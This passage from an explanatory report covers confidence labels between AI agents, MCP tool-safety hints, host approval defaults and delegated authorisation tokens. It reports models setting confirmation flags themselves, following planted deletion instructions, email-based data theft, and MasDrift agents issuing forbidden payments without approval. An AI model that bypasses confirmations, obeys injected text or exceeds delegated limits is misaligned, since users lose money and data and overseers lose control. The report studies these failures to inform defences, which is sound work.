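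ODNI's ICD 203 uses confidence levels to describe how good the basis for a judgement is. It treats the likelihood of an event separately and forbids analysts to put both in one sentence. The IPCC now also separates the two, and bases confidence on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. But in its 2007 assessment, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. A program that reads IPCC reports from both periods will find the same label used for a probability in the older reports and for a qualitative judgement in the newer ones.

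Written definitions have not made people consistent. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the framework inconsistently in their fifth assessment. The American rules arose from a failure, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, it was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it, and Congress responded by requiring reviews of how analysts express uncertainty. Yet a contributor to The Cipher Brief considers analysts "quite unlikely (yes, less than 30 percent of the time)" to consult the ranges when they write. That figure matches none of the directive's bands, which put "unlikely" at 20–45% and "very unlikely" at 5–20%.

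Readers and writers also interpret probability words differently. In a survey published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers assigned probabilities to such words. They largely agreed on "likely" and "probable" but not on "possible", and the policy officers, who act on the words, consistently gave lower figures than the analysts, who write them. Studies collected in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found that people use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%. They also read it as more probable when the outcome is worse, such as deafness rather than equally common insomnia.

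Language models learned these words from people and added problems of their own. The same paper tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Some models used firmer wording when they were more often right, but others did the opposite. These figures depend on how researchers turn words into numbers, either by rule of thumb or from surveys of human readers. If a model is right 70% of the time when it writes "likely", its error is 2.5 percentage points when measured from the midpoint of the ICD 203 range and 13 points from the midpoint of the IPCC range.

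A model that uses confidence words well may still misread them in another agent's message. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents won't necessarily give each other's stated confidence the right weight, even if the scores are accurate. Similarly, Schoenegger and colleagues found that two agents can read "high-risk" differently.

### Probabilities that do not add up

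Confidence scores can also be inconsistent when a system combines them, even if the scores mean the same thing in every component. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four specialist agents were asked which sector would produce the largest stock-market launch of an American AI startup in 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. Each agent saw one sector and gave the probability that its sector would win. Exactly one sector can win, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. If each probability were the dollar price of a ticket that pays $1 if its sector wins, someone who bought all four tickets would spend $2.50 and get back $1 whichever sector won.

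Kotawala measures the failure by the distance from the quoted numbers to the nearest set of numbers that obeys the rules of probability:

ε* = ‖p − Π(p)‖

Here p is the list of quoted probabilities and Π(p) is the closest permitted list. When exactly one outcome must happen, subtracting the same amount from every number usually gives the closest list. In the example, the total is 1.50 too high, so each number falls by 0.375, and the distance, or residual, is √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75 (Kotawala reports 0.749). A system can compute this residual before the winning sector is known.

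Kotawala proves when checking each component separately is enough. The proof covers systems that assign each question to one specialist and copy that specialist's number. In these systems, coherent specialists guarantee a coherent whole only if no logical constraint links questions that belong to different specialists. For example, a specialist that estimates both the Republican's and the Democrat's chances of winning a two-way race can make sure they add up to 1. If the two questions go to different specialists, both can answer 0.6, and neither can detect the error by checking only its own answers.

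To see how often this happens, Kotawala took 469 groups of logically related forecasting questions and distributed each group at random among four mid-sized models, repeating this four times for a total of 1,876 cases. The residual was above zero in 94% of the cases where exactly one outcome had to happen, 66% of those with a statement and its negation, 43% of those with an "or" and 33% of those with an "and". These shares overstate the problem because they count any departure from coherence, however small. In about half the cases the residual was at most 0.004, and repairing it brought no measurable benefit. The harm was mostly in the worst quarter of cases, where the residual exceeded 0.154.

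With a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average residual on questions with exactly one winner fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but the residual was still above zero in 97.8% of cases. Differences between models explain only part of the effect. When Kotawala used four separate runs of one model, between 22% and 60% of the average residual remained, depending on the type of question.

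Three obvious remedies fell short:

- Giving each specialist web search results raised the average residual from 0.260 to 0.283.
- Telling the specialists about the full set of outcomes brought it down to 0.066, but more than half of the question groups still had a residual above 0.05.
- Asking another language model to reconcile the numbers lowered the average from 0.214 to 0.028, though it made 7 of 100 groups worse.

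The repair that worked replaces the quoted numbers with the closest permitted list, which takes about a millisecond and no further model calls. For example, it would change quotes of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.425, 0.325, 0.225 and 0.025. Kotawala concedes that the comparison favours this method, because the program receives the constraint explicitly while the models in the other remedies have to infer it from text. A planner built on a strong reasoning model, which could question the specialists repeatedly, also produced no incoherent results in 200 trials, but it needed nearly seven times as many calls. Alternatively, every specialist can answer every question and the results can be averaged. The averages are coherent if each specialist's own answers are, but this multiplies the number of questions by the number of specialists.

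Semantic drift is a mismatch between a producer's rule and a consumer's, whereas incoherence arises among several producers and can occur even if none of them has changed its rule. The two also need different checks. Two agents that answer 0.7 and 0.3 to opposite questions have a residual of zero even if both events happen half the time, so a coherence check cannot detect that their numbers are no longer calibrated. Kotawala warns operators about this and advises them to report calibration alongside the residual. A sudden rise in the residual can still be a clue to drift, for instance if one specialist has started to report the strength of its evidence instead of a probability.

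### Sending confidence in a structured field

Several proposals would have agents attach confidence to each message in a fixed format. This would at least preserve the score as messages pass between agents, and preserving it helped receiving models in tests by Shi and colleagues. A common format also makes it easier to log scores and compare them with results.

*Trustworthy Multi-Agent Systems* presents the Argent Signaling Protocol as a way to reduce semantic drift. The protocol adds a short header to every answer, with fields for certainty (@C), grounding in the source material (@G), randomness (@S) and an index of the kind of evidence behind each claim. A controller uses the header to determine whether to repair the answer or stop it. In a test of three small models on 27 questions about a pharmaceutical licence agreement, the models passed 21 of 81 attempts with the header and controller,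 compared with 12 without them. In a second test, a filter between two agents blocked 24 of 27 answers and let no ungrounded answer through. Any filter that blocks almost everything will let few ungrounded answers through, so it matters more how this one would treat mostly good answers. Neither test shows that answers with the same @C value are correct equally often across different models.

*MARC* (c4tz, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body. It defines low, medium and high confidence bands. Each deployment sets its own thresholds and must document them. The draft warns that a receiver should not assume another system's "high" means the same thing unless it knows how that system calibrates its scores. A message may name the calibration scheme, but this field is optional, so a valid message can give a band without indicating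 its scale.

c4tz also requires a field that identifies what the confidence refers to. It may be the answer, the question of whether to answer directly at all, or the action the agent has chosen. Suppose the reader finds two account numbers in an email and asks the supplier which one to use. A "low" on that message would normally mean that the reader should not answer yet, not that it doubts its own question. Without the extra field, the planner could take the same "low" as a verdict on an account number. The draft separates a model's estimate of whether it can handle a request from its confidence in the finished answer for a similar reason.

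*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) proposes that each agent declare the configuration it believes it ran under, the evidence it can offer for its claims, and what it could not verify. It finds that existing protocols between agents have no field for the configuration or the evidence. Recording the configuration would help with drift because a consumer could see that the model behind a score had changed and stop relying on old calibration figures. The declaration still comes from the producer, however, and the paper leaves open where a system should validate it.

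Two agents that report confidence in the same field don't necessarily use the same scale. Somebody has to compare their scores with outcomes to put them on a common one. The consumer can do this by recording each producer's scores and outcomes and using that record to translate new scores, as the gateway did with agent B. This works only if the consumer starts a new record when the model or the mix of cases changes.

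Zhu and colleagues build the comparison into training instead. Their agents debate a question and attach a score from 0 to 10 to each answer. Once the score is rescaled to a number w between 0 and 1, the training reward for it is proportional to

z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent maximises this reward on average by reporting its true chance of being right. If it is right 60% of the time, reporting 0.6 earns an average of −0.67, and reporting 0.9 earns −0.98. A further reward for correct answers after the debate teaches agents to make use of each other's scores. Together with a more varied set of starting answers, this beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions. Zhu and colleagues' formulation assumes that the agents are copies of one model with the same training, whereas the agents in a payment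 system may come from several companies, none of which can retrain the others' models.

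## Labels that say whether a tool is safe to run

Developers who distrust a confidence score can compare it with outcomes and correct the scale. With a permission label, the host has to make the right decision before the tool runs, because the first bad outcome may be a deleted database. In March 2025, MCP's maintainers added four optional annotations, which they call hints, to help with this decision.

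### The four hints and their defaults

| Hint | What "true" means | Value to assume if missing | What a host may do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool creates, changes and deletes nothing in any system | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not only additions | true | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
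| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an unpredictable or changing set of entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The definitions follow the Model Context Protocol documentation, which adds that destructiveHint and idempotentHint matter mainly for tools that are not read-only. The last column follows examples from the protocol's maintainers.

The defaults are cautious. A host should assume that a tool without hints makes changes that may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches the outside world. A host that follows this rule already takes every precaution with such a tool, so adding a destructiveHint of true does not change how the host behaves. Only values that differ from the defaults change its behavior, and each removes a precaution, so these are the values a dishonest author would choose.

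To guard against dishonest authors, the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Reviewers of the original proposal doubted that the annotations would then be of much use. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the protocol's maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install and draw no finer distinctions.

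### Honest authors with different definitions

Trust does not help when an honest author and an honest host understand a hint differently. This is most likely with openWorldHint, because what counts as "external" depends on where the server runs. "External" might mean outside the company's network or outside the local machine.

Suppose the payment company keeps its supplier register on a server in its own building, and a tool looks up entries there. The tool's world is closed if "external" means outside the company's network, but open if it means outside the user's computer. If the company later moves the register to a cloud provider, the tool's world becomes open under both readings, but its code doesn't change, so nobody has a reason to revisit the hint.

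Under either reading, openWorldHint may not reflect the danger, which is that a stranger's text reaches the model. The reader agent's mailbox may be on the company's own server and have a well-defined address, yet anyone can write to it. A tool author who thinks in terms of networks would set openWorldHint to false, and a host that relied on this would stop checking the emails for planted instructions. The MCP maintainers recommend treating anything considered external to a tool as a possible source of untrusted content, but the tool's author still has to decide what is external.

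Companies that build on MCP have also reworded the hints. In its advice on planning tools, OpenAI reserves openWorldHint for tools that access the public internet or open-ended external entities, but in its submission rules it asks for the label on tools that interact with "external systems, accounts, public platforms" or that create publicly visible content. A tool that logs in to one bank fits the second wording much better than the first.

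The definitions of destructiveHint differ more seriously. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additions. In its planning advice, OpenAI tells developers to set the hint to true if a tool can cause "irreversible or difficult to reverse outcomes", although it refers them to MCP's schema for the canonical definition. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), also explains the hint as meaning irreversible actions. Overwriting a document that has a saved version history is a destructive change but easy to reverse, while a bank transfer is hard to reverse but not a destructive change in MCP's sense. The payment tool's "non-destructive" label is therefore defensible under MCP's definition but wrong under OpenAI's.

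A host can also use a hint for a new purpose. *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's command-line coding agent runs tools in parallel if their readOnlyHint is true. This is usually safe, because two reads don't overwrite each other. But a tool can use computing resources and still count as read-only under MCP's definition, and running calls in parallel increases the load at any one moment. If a developer correctly labels a slow database report as read-only, expecting the host to skip a prompt, the host may run a dozen copies of it at once.

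The idempotentHint label conveys little because its value is only yes or no. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a payment that goes through but whose acknowledgment never arrives. The agent tries again, and the company pays the invoice twice. An idempotentHint value of true would indicate to the host that a second attempt is harmless, but it does not supply an identifier that lets the bank recognise both attempts as the same payment. A tool can include such an identifier among its inputs, but the host then has to learn how that particular tool uses it.

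### What servers declare

Trofimov and Novikov also measured how servers use the hints. In July 2026 they asked all 9,234 remote servers in MCP's official registry for their lists of tools, without calling any of the tools. The 4,838 servers that returned a list offered 98,291 tools, and 74.0% of these carried at least one hint.

Much of that figure comes from a single publisher, which supplies 45.0% of the tools and sets all four hints on every one. Among other publishers' tools, 52.8% carry at least one hint and 30.3% carry all four, but the most common choice is to set none (47.2%). The large publisher's usual combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) appears on 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from other publishers. A high share of tools with hints may therefore reflect one publisher's template more than thousands of separate judgments.

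Popular servers may use hints even less. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, connected to 100 servers chosen largely by GitHub stars and found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). The two samples cover different kinds of server, so neither figure represents MCP as a whole.

Only 12.9% of the tools in the census have a destructiveHint that applies. Servers set the hint on 65.8% of tools, but most of these also have readOnlyHint set to true, and destructiveHint is only relevant to tools that can change something. Excluding the large publisher barely changes the share of tools with a destructiveHint that applies (11.7%).

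Only 3.1% of tools have a hint that declares them destructive. Another 9.8% can change things and have a hint that declares them non-destructive, which lets a cautious host drop its warning. Where the hint applies, then, authors declare tools non-destructive about three times as often as destructive. Many of these non-destructive hints may be correct, since plenty of tools only add records, but the census can't confirm this because it covers declarations and not behaviour.

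Some distributors check the hints before they list a tool. According to OpenAI's submission rules, wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejecting plugins, and OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announces that developers must now explain their hints before they submit. In the forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection that asks for an explicit true or false on every tool, with a justification based on what the tool does. This makes authors think about each value, but it also holds them to the reviewer's definition. An author who follows MCP's wording and labels a payment tool non-destructive could fail a review that uses OpenAI's definition.

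### Descriptions and the code behind them

A model that chooses between tools relies mainly on their names, inputs and written descriptions, and it can't read their code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the two disagree. Their definition of an inconsistent tool T is

DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim)

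where Φ stands for what the tool does for its user and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, each as the description claims it and as the code actually produces it. The symbol ⊄ here means "is not contained in". A tool is inconsistent if its function differs from the description in either direction, or if it has an effect that the description leaves out. A description that warns of an effect the code never has would pass the second test.

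The definition covers four kinds of functional mismatch. A file search tool overclaims if its description promises to search local and cloud files but its code searches only local ones. The code may also do more than the description discloses, or do something else altogether, such as deleting the file. In the fourth kind, the description is too vague to check, as with "process local files". There are also three kinds of undisclosed effect: heavy use of resources, lasting changes to the system, and sending data elsewhere.

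To find such cases, Shi and colleagues built a detector that gathers a tool's code, including functions it calls up to three levels down, and gives it to a language model with the tool's description. The detector prompts the model once to confirm that the description and code agree, and once to find a disagreement. If the answers differ, it uses a third prompt to decide between them. On 400 real pairs of descriptions and code that people had checked, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second alone found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure found 97.46%, and 96.00% of its alarms were correct.

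The detector flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 tools had no usable description to compare, so the rate among those it could check was 11.20%. Of the 2,214 servers, all written in Python, 35% had at least one inconsistent tool, and 8% accounted for 60% of the cases.

The true rate of inconsistency is probably somewhat higher. The 400 checked pairs were split evenly between tools the detector had flagged and tools it had passed, but it passed far more tools than it flagged. It missed inconsistencies in 5 of the 200 passed pairs. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 among the 15,123 tools it passed, while about 1,830 of its 1,907 alarms would be correct. The rate would then be 13% of checkable tools, and the detector would have found about 83% of inconsistencies, not 97%. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but the 97% figure depends heavily on the sample's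 even split.

Inconsistencies can be accidental or deliberate. A description goes stale when a developer changes the code but not the text, just as "verified" went stale when the analyst's team dropped the phone call. A deceptive description is one its writer knew was false from the start. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two kinds but don't count how many there are of each, and they often can't be told apart from a single snapshot of the code.

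One of Shi and colleagues' cases is a tool that submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, a prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order directly. The developer may have removed the prompt, planned it and never built it, or lied. Overclaims of this general kind make up 35.4% of the cases, and they suspect that many describe features developers only intended to add. A project's version history could help explain the mismatch, since an older version that did ask for approval would point to a stale description. Developers can prevent staleness by updating the description with the code, but this wouldn't stop a developer from lying.

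The comparison that produced the 9.93% rate did not include the four hints, so the rate doesn't measure how often they are wrong. An example from the same paper suggests how a wrong hint could arise. A tool described as a weather query also saves the city in the user's history, updates a profile and reports the query to an analytics service. An author who thinks of the tool as a query would probably set readOnlyHint to true, but that would be wrong under MCP's definition, because a read-only tool doesn't create or update data in any system.

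### Neither side asks the user

A host can ignore even an accurate hint. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to trace through the source code of 41 open-source hosts and determine what each does by default when a model calls an MCP tool. The hosts were 25 applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building agents.

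By default, 32 of the 41 hosts (16 applications and all 16 SDKs) run the tool without any approval step. Another seven ask the user before ordinary calls. Of the remaining two, Qwen Code has a language model decide, and Codex CLI uses the hints. It skips the prompt for tools whose hints mark them as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex CLI setting that treats a tool without hints as the specification recommends, so the user gets a prompt.

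On the other 39 hosts, destructiveHint, the hint that most directly concerns damage, changed nothing. Some of these hosts ask the user for confirmation whether or not the hint is set, and the rest don't ask even when it is. Other hints can still matter on some of them. VS Code, for example, doesn't ask about tools marked read-only. The maintainers' own test is that an annotation should change some concrete action by a client, and destructiveHint did that on almost none of the hosts in the sample.

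A broader survey had similar results. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) classified 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% contain a step that blocks a tool until the user approves it, while 20.0% have neither this step nor a list where users can enable and disable tools. Hosts can also be too strict. In a forum thread called *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, developers complain that ChatGPT shows a "write" badge and asks for permission on tools they have marked read-only.

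The server could itself request confirmation from the user through an MCP mechanism called elicitation, in which the server sends a question and the host relays it to the user. Few servers use it for dangerous actions. Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 repositories from the registry and looked for tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 90% of such tools have no confirmation on the server's side (95% interval 82% to 95%). About 70% have neither a confirmation nor a destructive hint, and 20% have only the hint. Most of the remaining 10% require a confirmation that the model can supply itself, for instance by adding "confirm=true" to its call.

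Even a server that asks for confirmation may act without the user's answer. In the sample, 168 tools ask the user by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 30 of them proceed, 100 accept a confirmation from the model, and 38 refuse. One database server in the registry asks before it drops a database but goes ahead if the host does not support the question. By default, hosts such as Cline and LibreChat neither relay the server's question nor ask their own, so the server drops the database without anyone seeing a prompt.

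Developers on both sides have reasons to leave confirmation to the other. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, skip their own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". SDK developers leave approval to whoever builds an application with their library, and 12 of the 16 SDKs provide an option or a hook for it. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't prescribe how an application should involve that person or what a server should do if the host can't ask. The server also can't detect whether the host has already asked. A server author who sets destructiveHint to true may take the label to mean that the host will check with the user, but most hosts in the study ignore it.

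Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call runs by default without waiting for a person's approval. This share depends mostly on which applications are included. The 16 applications without an approval step account for 64% of the pairs, and the server asks for approval or refuses the call in only some of these, about 3.3% of all pairs. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the share to 47.5%, although Yao and colleagues had to rely on documentation for these. Adding the SDKs to the original 25 applications raises it to 74.9%. All of these figures count combinations of software under default settings. They don't measure how many people use each combination or have changed the settings.

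Yao and colleagues confirmed part of this by running seven hosts against a test server with a tool that deletes notes. Five hosts deleted the note without prompting the user when the tool had only a destructive hint. When the server required a confirmation flag, the model set the flag itself. Some models also followed deletion instructions that an attacker had planted in the text they read.

### What honouring the defaults would change

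Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if one side changed its behaviour. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that an automatic filter had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out to be harmless.

| Change | Destructive pairs that run without approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs in which the user gets a prompt |
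|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a hint marks the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered the server | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying questions helps little because so few servers send any. Making every tool refuse would close the gap completely, but most calls would fail. Some of these would be calls the user had already approved in the host, because the server can't detect that approval.

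The third row follows the defaults that MCP already recommends, and it has by far the largest effect with a bearable burden. Of 1,000 destructive pairs, 54 would run without approval instead of 607. Prompts for harmless tools would rise from 325 to 826 per 1,000 flagged pairs. The burden depends on how often the agent calls each kind of tool. If it calls harmless flagged tools twenty times as often as destructive ones, and the shares for pairs hold for calls, there would be about 18 more needless prompts for each additional destructive call that reaches a person. Tool authors could reduce these prompts by adding accurate hints, since many would come from harmless tools that have none.

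The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools with a reassuring hint and no confirmation on the server. This figure is an underestimate for tools in general because the filter missed most destructive tools. When Yao and colleagues include the missed tools, the share across all 41 hosts is at least 10.6%.

They describe such tools as wrongly declaring themselves non-destructive, but some of these declarations may be correct by MCP's definition. The study counts sending a message or moving money as destructive, and both can be pure additions. The payment tool would fall into this group, and a host that followed every default to the letter would still send the money without asking. Better compliance with the defaults can't fix a disagreement about the word. Hosts could avoid it by exempting only read-only tools, which Yao and colleagues mention as a stricter option with more prompts. (Their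 own labels also err in the other direction. Human reviewers judged some of the "destructive" actions reversible, such as renaming a project, and at the rates they found, about 12% of the tools counted as destructive would drop out.)

### Hints or enforcement

The MCP maintainers argue that hints are useful even if some are wrong. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to trust their hints and can use them to decide which calls need approval. A policy program can combine hints with other evidence, for example to block open-world tools in a session that has accessed private data. Hints also take little work to add. The counterfactual gives this case some quantitative support, since hosts could prevent most unapproved destructive calls by following the existing defaults, without any new technology.

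The maintainers also acknowledge that a hint can be false, and that even a true one describes a single tool, whereas danger often comes from a combination. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone, but an attacker can use it to steal data if the same session contains a tool that can send the results to a stranger and the model follows instructions hidden in a message. The maintainers therefore distinguish a hint from a contract, and if safety depends on a statement being true, they want something other than the annotation to guarantee it, such as network controls, a sandbox (a closed environment where a program can do only limited damage) or the authorisation system.

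This kind of enforcement works even if the two sides disagree about what a label such as "safely" or "read-only" means. Shi and colleagues found a tool described as running database queries "safely" that executes any command it receives and saves the changes. If the company connects the tool through a database account that can only read data, the changes fail. The payment company could similarly have its bank refuse transfers to new accounts until a person confirms them through a separate channel.

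But somebody has to set up these controls for each system, and they can block too much or too little. A read-only account blocks the update a user wants as well as the one an attacker planted, and a sandbox can't check whether a payment is the right one. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while businesses want more annotations than MCP now has. Several proposals would add some.

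The two approaches suit different decisions, so they compete less than the argument suggests. A host can safely let any server's hint add a precaution, since a false hint causes at worst an unnecessary prompt. Letting a hint remove a precaution is safe only if the server is trustworthy and its author uses the host's definition, or if some outside control limits the damage. Under the cautious defaults, the practical value of hints comes almost entirely from removing precautions, so they are most useful for cutting needless prompts within limits that something else enforces.

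Yao and colleagues also propose letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only if nobody had been asked. This would avoid many of the refusals in the last row of the table. But the declaration would be a new label for servers to interpret, and the hosts that ask for approval today don't all ask about the same things. VS Code makes exceptions for read-only tools and sandboxed servers, and Crush approves calls automatically when it runs without a user present. Both could declare that they obtain human approval, and a server that assumed this covered every call would sometimes be wrong.

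## Approvals and authority passed from one agent to another

A tool hint describes what a tool does on every call, whereas an approval covers a particular act, within limits and for a certain time. In the payment system, the planner reduces the manager's decision to the word "approved", so every later component has to infer which act the manager approved, within what limits and for how long.

### From one invoice to a whole supplier

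Suppose a manager signs off invoice 311, for €4,200, from a supplier called Hartwell.

| Part of the approval | What the manager decided | What a later component might assume |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved | The manager responsible for this budget | Anyone entitled to write "approved" |
| Kind of approver | A person who read the invoice | A person, a spending rule or a language model |
| Action | Pay invoice 311 | Pay Hartwell |
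| Limits | €4,200, to the account on the invoice | Any sum under the payment limit, to Hartwell's current account |
| Duration | Until the invoice is due | Until someone objects |

The planner writes "Hartwell, invoice 311: approved". A summary in the agents' shared memory shortens this to "Hartwell invoice approved", which is clear enough while there is only one invoice. Another agent then tidies the memory and moves the status to Hartwell's supplier record. A month later, invoice 340 arrives for €9,000. The planner looks up Hartwell, finds "approved" and sends the payment.

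The manager's approval was real, but it was not for invoice 340. An auditor who checks that every payment has an approval will find one for each. If the company adds a rule that passes all invoices from approved suppliers, the log will show the same word for a manager's decision and the rule's output.

### Limits that agents lose or ignore

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 600 simulated office tasks to measure how well agents preserve users' limits when they delegate work. In one task, agents must check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but must not issue any payments until the user approves, even though they have the tool to do so. There is no attacker, so the only pressure to exceed those limits comes from the job itself.

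Across five models, a single agent took a forbidden action in an average of 0.4% of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7%. When supervisor agents divided the work among subordinates, the rate was 11.7%, although these teams also completed more tasks (97.1%, compared with about 86%). The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three.

Xu and colleagues blame the supervisors' restatement of the task, but their figures only partly support this. With Qwen3.7 Plus in three-level teams, agents took forbidden actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the language model that judged the transcripts found the limit weakened or missing in only 1.3%. In most of these cases, the limit apparently reached the agent that broke it. In a separate check, the judge caught 83% of the losses that people had labelled, so its misses are unlikely to explain the gap. The agents may have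 ignored the limit, or they may have taken their supervisor's instruction as the approval they were waiting for. Only the second would be drift, and the study doesn't separate the two.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. Its supervised teams lost the limit in nearly half of the tasks but took a forbidden action in only 1.0%. When Sol supervised agents running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate of forbidden actions rose to 24.9%, compared with 9.4% for teams made up entirely of Nano. If a company tests its payment system with a strong model throughout, then switches the agents that make the calls to a cheaper model, a lost limit that was harmless in testing could therefore lead to forbidden payments.

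### Scopes and tokens

Access-control systems record authority more precisely than agents do. OAuth 2.0 is a popular standard for giving a program limited access to a person's data or accounts on another service. An authorization server issues the program a token to send with its requests. The token usually carries scopes, which are short names for what its holder may do.

Scopes are labels too, and *RFC 8693*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one token for another, leaves their meaning to each service. Suppose a company's accounting service and its bank both accept a scope called "payments.write". The accounting service lets the holder draft a payment for someone else to release, while the bank lets the holder send money. A manager who knows the scope from the accounting service may grant it to an agent that also deals with the bank, without realizing that the agent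 can then send money, even though both services enforce the scope correctly by their own rules.

Combining scopes can widen the grant further. Jones and colleagues interpret a program's request for several scopes at several services as a request for each of those scopes at each service. A planner that needs to read bank balances and write to the ledger might request "read" and "write" for both. It would then hold four rights instead of two, including the right to write to the bank.

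A scope is also too coarse to express a single payment, such as 45 euros to a particular merchant. *RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, therefore lets a program request a structured grant. Its example of a bank transfer has fields for the amount, currency, payee, account and reference. These fields preserve most of what the manager decided about invoice 311. The authorization server must reject any field it doesn't recognise.

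The meaning of the fields still depends on the service. Lodderstedt and colleagues give an example in which "write" access includes the right to read, but another service could keep the two separate. They acknowledge that, as a result, there is no standard way to tell whether one arbitrary grant allows more than another.

An approval also covers the people and programs involved. *RFC 8693* distinguishes impersonation, in which a service can't tell the agent from the user, from delegation, in which the token names both. A delegation token for the payment system could name the manager as its subject and the payment agent as its current actor. It could also list the planner and analyst as earlier actors, but these entries are "informational only", and a service must not use them to decide on access. If the analyst should never have handled this payment, the bank can see its name in the token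 but can't refuse the payment for that reason.

According to a draft on actor chains from the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, *RFC 8693* does not define how to preserve and validate the delegation path over several exchanges. The draft proposes six ways to do so. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards also have no consistent way to classify actors by type. A service that reads a name in the actor field may not be able to determine whether it belongs to a person, a fixed program or a language model.

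Expiry times on tokens help limit how long an approval lasts, but exchanging a token doesn't closely link the new one to the old one. The payment agent might exchange the planner's token for a new one on Monday. If the manager withdraws her approval on Tuesday and the company cancels the planner's token, the new token may still work until it expires, unless the company has built its own way to cancel both.

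### Credentials that can only be narrowed

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server each time it passes authority on. Macaroons, a type of credential introduced by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), avoid this by letting holders add restrictions themselves. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard.

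Each of Niyikiza's tokens lists the tools its holder may call and the values it may give them. The holder can derive a new token for another agent, but only with equal or narrower authority. For a restriction C on any value v, this means

C_child(v) ⇒ C_parent(v)

so the new token may accept a value only if the old one does. If the planner may pay up to €5,000 to either of two suppliers, it can give the payment agent a token for exactly €4,200 to Hartwell. The payment agent cannot raise the sum or add a supplier. Before the tool runs, a checking program verifies the signatures and restrictions of the whole chain without contacting the server that issued the first token.

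This preserves numerical limits very well, but what the values refer to still depends on the tool. If the token names "Hartwell" instead of an account number and someone changes Hartwell's bank details, the token stays valid and the money goes to the new account.

Niyikiza also warns that the tokens do not restrict how many permitted calls an agent makes. Until its token expired, the payment agent could use it to send Hartwell another €4,200, so the approval of one invoice would again work as approval of the supplier. The company could prevent this by adding the invoice number to the restrictions and having the tool refuse to pay the same invoice twice.

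The basic design does not cover approval by a person. The draft suggests what an extension should define, including which details of a request the approver signs, how to check that the signature is recent, and whose signatures count. These items cover much of the table for invoice 311.

Narrowing also requires each agent to judge what the next one needs, and Xu and colleagues found that agents do this badly. They tested a policy that agents could keep or narrow at each handoff. It prevented all forbidden actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required and cut task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. They also tested a fixed policy, which a separate agent derived from the user's original request and stored where the working agents couldn't change it. This policy reduced forbidden actions with every set of models, blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and changed completion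 by at most 4.5 points.

The experiment did not use Niyikiza's tokens, and ordinary code might narrow a policy more sensibly than a language model. In the main runs, the software also automatically approved every confirmation request, so the results don't show what a real user would have allowed.

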